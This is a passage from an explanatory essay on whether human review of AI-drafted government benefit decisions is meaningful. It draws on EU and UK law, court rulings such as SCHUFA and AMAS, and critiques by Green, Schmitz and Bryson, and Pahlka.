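The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, Blasek (2025) notes, there would be a gap in legal protection. The bank couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made a decision that anyone could challenge.

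The same reasoning may apply within one agency. If Peter nearly always approves what the agent proposes, a court might treat the proposal as the decision. Austrian judges considered this question in a case about AMAS, an algorithm the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Jobseekers it placed in the lowest of three groups could not get the most expensive training. The data protection authority banned it in 2020. A court lifted the ban, but the supreme administrative court overturned that ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment and ordered a fresh review, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

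In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes what persuaded it. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her prospects. Their training covered factors the algorithm left out, such as debts, housing and motivation. They could correct the algorithm's result, and sometimes had to, and the software could not change it back. The service also tracked these corrections so that managers could step in if advisers routinely accepted the algorithm's results.

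On paper, this describes real involvement well. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the court saw no sign of this, given the service's guidelines and controls. Figures on how often advisers changed a classification would have been better evidence. The ruling came too late for the tool. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had already deleted the data.

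### Britain moves the person to after the decision

Until February 2026, British law had much the same rule as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets an agency leave most significant decisions entirely to software. If a decision has "no meaningful human involvement", the agency must tell the person about it, let her respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, but an agency can still automate them if a law authorises it and there is a substantial public interest.

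Anna's claim depends on her payslips, so a British agency could let the agent refuse it and involve Peter only if she asked. Shoosmiths concludes that public bodies have largely lost their legal incentive to involve a person before a decision is made. The Act therefore does little to preserve Peter's job as a verifier if the agency wants to cut it to save money. It does protect a different job for him, hearing complaints about decisions that have already taken effect.

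Draft guidance published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, sets a fairly demanding standard for an agency that does want to count Peter as involved. As *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) summarises it, the reviewer must look at every decision before it takes effect, be able to alter it, understand the system's limits, and take account of the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough, so an agency that audits one claim in fifty must treat all fifty as automated and offer every claimant the safeguards.

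The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules if the process includes "an opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would satisfy the test. For other bodies, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which cases count as having meaningful involvement, so a future government could weaken the ordinary test too.

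Organisations already misjudge how much their software decides. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers said their recruitment software supported human decisions, while the regulator's evidence suggested that the software often made them. Government agencies may be more careful, but they have the same reason to prefer describing their software as support for human decisions.

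### Equipping the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest protection, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about their AI's bias and still passed some of it on. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

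These duties do not yet bind a benefits office. The amendment that postponed them took effect in July 2026, days before many of them were due to start. Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule protecting Anna from a fully automated refusal.

The American memorandum covers any AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, so the argument about "solely" doesn't arise. If Peter approves a refusal that the agent drafted, the draft is still a principal basis for the decision, and his approval doesn't take the system outside the rules. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and a new administration can replace the whole memorandum, as the current administration did with its predecessor's.

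Canada's directive, as it stood in 2021, was simpler. It graded decisions by their likely impact and required a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels. This requirement is easy to understand and audit, but the person may spend only a few seconds on the decision.

### Two hundred approvals a day

If Peter approves 200 of the agent's draft decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day without a break, he has an average of two minutes and 15 seconds for each.

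Under the ICO's draft criteria, the number of claims alone doesn't decide whether his involvement is meaningful. If 180 claims take a minute each to check against the payslips and 20 take ten minutes, he has 380 minutes of work and can do it properly. If 60 take ten minutes and the other 140 take one, he has 740 minutes of work, or over 12 hours, so he must be approving some claims without considering the relevant facts.

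The information and powers a reviewing official has matter as much as his time. If his screen shows only "average weekly earnings: £360", he can't take account of a payslip he hasn't seen. If he needs his manager's permission to change a refusal, it is doubtful that he has the power to change it. If he selects all 200 drafts and clicks "approve", he hasn't reviewed any of them.

In Britain, a decision that fails this test can still be lawful, but Anna is entitled to the four safeguards. If the agency wrongly counts Peter's click as involvement, it may never offer them to her, which could leave her worse off than if there had been no reviewer. The agency can avoid this by giving every claimant the safeguards, whether or not it thinks a person was involved.

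The same facts would lead to a different result under Article 14. A system that displayed all five payslips beside the draft, explained its known weaknesses and had a working "reject" button could meet much of the article when the agency bought it, even if Peter never had time to press the button. The agency's own duty to support its overseers is more useful here, because it is hard to see how giving someone 12 hours of work in a seven-and-a-half-hour day could count as support.

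Either way, an inspector's best evidence would be a record of what Peter did, such as how often he opened the payslips, how long he spent on the difficult claims, and which drafts he changed. If he changed few, that might only mean the agent is good. But suppose an independent audit finds 1% of the agent's drafts wrong. Peter approves 4,000 in a 20-day month, so about 40 should contain an error. If he has changed none, he isn't reviewing them in any useful sense.

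### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem goes deeper than badly designed screens. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight.

1. These policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that people oversee them.
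2. For the condition to protect anyone, the overseers must notice when the algorithm is wrong or unfair and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this, and attempts to make them better at it have not solved the problem.
4. The policies therefore leave the algorithm's faults in place while making its use look acceptable.
5. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to stop it.

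The third premise is too strong if it means that people catch nothing. Reviewers in the wildlife experiment caught about three quarters of the errors when they had the full article. But a weaker version is enough for Green's argument. If overseers miss a large and unknown share of errors, their presence can't justify using a system that would be unacceptable without them. Their working conditions make this worse. Green pointed out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

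The fourth premise is that some systems would never have gone into use if officials had been unable to promise a human check. This political claim is harder to test, but it seems likely. The Austrian employment service defended its algorithm as only a "second opinion" for its advisers, a defence that Green criticises, and the court eventually accepted the tool because of the advisers' role. But a regulator that doubts the human role can also stop a system, as the Austrian data protection authority did with its ban.

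Legal liability and blame within the office may fall on different parties. Data protection law puts most duties on the organisation that controls the data, and Shoosmiths notes that a person harmed by a breach can claim compensation from it. Anna would sue the agency, and Peter would not have to pay her, but his manager could still hold him responsible for the refusal he signed. Blame doesn't always fall on junior staff, since the Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government. It may fall on them more often when an error affects only one claimant and the press never reports it.

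Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main protection. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 8% of eligible claimants, and the agency will accept at most 2%. Its reviewers would need to catch three quarters of the wrong refusals. When the agency tests them on old claims with known answers, they catch half, which would leave 4% of eligible claimants wrongly refused. Under Green's proposal, the agency would then have to improve the agent, change the reviewers' work or abandon the plan. Under an ordinary oversight rule, it could have gone ahead once it had appointed the reviewers.

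This is clearly better than trusting that a human in the loop will work, but it also needs a comparison with what the agency does now. If the agency's officials already wrongly refuse 6% of eligible claimants, the new arrangement is better than the old one even though it misses the 2% target. A rule that tests only the new arrangement could therefore keep a worse one in place.

### A hearing, and someone who answers

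Human review can also be useful for reasons that have little to do with spotting errors. When Anna asks for a review, she can tell Peter that the £540 week was cover for a sick colleague, so he doesn't have to discover this himself. Experiments in which people search for a machine's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how well this kind of review works. The review also lets Anna make her case to someone who can change the decision, which she might value even if she lost.

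Green's argument does little to weaken this reply, but the reply doesn't support involving a person before every decision is made. The hearing can come afterwards, as in Britain, and it helps only people who ask for one. Someone who needs the money for Friday's rent may not be able to wait for a hearing, and the claimants in Michigan who never answered the agency's questionnaires probably wouldn't have requested one. Peter also has to listen with an open mind. If he begins by asking the agent whether its refusal was right, he may talk to Anna without really reviewing the decision.

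Someone must also be accountable for the decision, and an AI system, unlike an official, has no career to lose. Schmitz and Bryson add that an engineer could make the system respond to a penalty, but could just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. If an agency treats the system as the responsible party, responsibility disappears into what they call an "ethics sink".

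Schmitz and Bryson's Moral Agency Framework sets three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. The first is a clear and just line of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. Accountability would be unjust if it fell on a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person who absorbs the blame for a system he couldn't control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Such a person can be punished but has no real discretion. Civil servants usually accept limits on their discretion, and in exchange they face little personal blame if they follow the rules. If Peter has two minutes per claim and takes the blame for every error, he has little discretion and none of the usual protection.

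The second condition is that staff can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate. Schmitz and Bryson think this is always feasible in a bureaucracy, because people can still read the laws and decisions. Opaque software need not make oversight impossible. An official can check whether an AI system has found the disputed points in two documents by reading the documents, even if nobody understands how the model works.

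It is a weaker answer to Green. An official who has the documents and a few hours can feasibly verify one output, but Green doubts that people do it well in practice. Anna's case is harder still, because the agent's refusal is consistent with everything in her file. Schmitz and Bryson allow for verification within "some prespecified range of certainty", which leaves the agency to choose the range. Green's test in advance would show whether the agency's staff can verify outputs within that range.

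The third condition is that AI must not weaken either of a bureaucracy's purposes, carrying out the law and stewardship. A system can meet the other two conditions and still fail this one. Suppose the agent decides claims accurately, Peter's superior answers for it, and staff can verify its work, but the agency then cuts so many staff that it can't cope when the supplier goes bankrupt or claims double in a recession. The agency has become more efficient but less able to provide the stability it is supposed to provide.

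Schmitz and Bryson expect such conflicts to be rare, because most agencies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. That may be optimistic when an agency buys AI to employ fewer people. The framework also has no measure of stewardship, so an agency could easily claim to have met the third condition. More concretely, they suggest testing whether a government with bad intentions could quickly turn the system against the public.

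### When a safeguard becomes a form

All of these proposals depend on agencies carrying them out sensibly. Pahlka (2024), who has worked on American government technology for years, warns that rules often stop making sense as they pass down the hierarchy, which she calls the "cascade of rigidity".

Her main example is a federal information security law. It offers about 300 controls, and a software team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its project, but teams routinely have to implement all 300. The managers who must approve the software don't know which controls matter, and a compliance officer who lets a team skip some takes a risk and gains nothing. The extra work can take months or years and leaves less time for testing, so the software ends up less secure.

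A duty of human oversight could easily go the same way. The law might require meaningful involvement. The department's guidance might then require an official to review each output, and the local office might add a box to the screen marked "I have reviewed this decision". Peter would tick 200 boxes a day. The agency would have a perfect record of compliance, but ticking the boxes would use up some of the time Peter needed for the payslips.

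Pahlka's examples show how this can happen, but not how often. She was writing about President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, and the guidance under it had already improved by the time she wrote. An early draft seemed to suggest that negative public feedback might be enough to stop a project, but the final version made clear that it wasn't. Still, an office can follow today's rules just as rigidly.

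Her warning also applies to Green's alternative. She cites an official estimate that federal agencies take four years on average to make a rule through public consultation, and a model would be out of date long before that. A city council could probably approve a system much faster. An agency could also ask the public to approve the use of AI and a maximum error rate, instead of a particular model, and then retest its reviewers whenever the model changed.

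Pahlka would keep safeguards, but she argues that agencies need fewer layers of approval and more people who understand both the technology and the work. She also argues that leaders should hold those people accountable for results instead of for following a process. In Peter's office, this would mean judging the review by how many wrong refusals it prevents, and letting him decide which of the 200 claims to spend ten minutes on.
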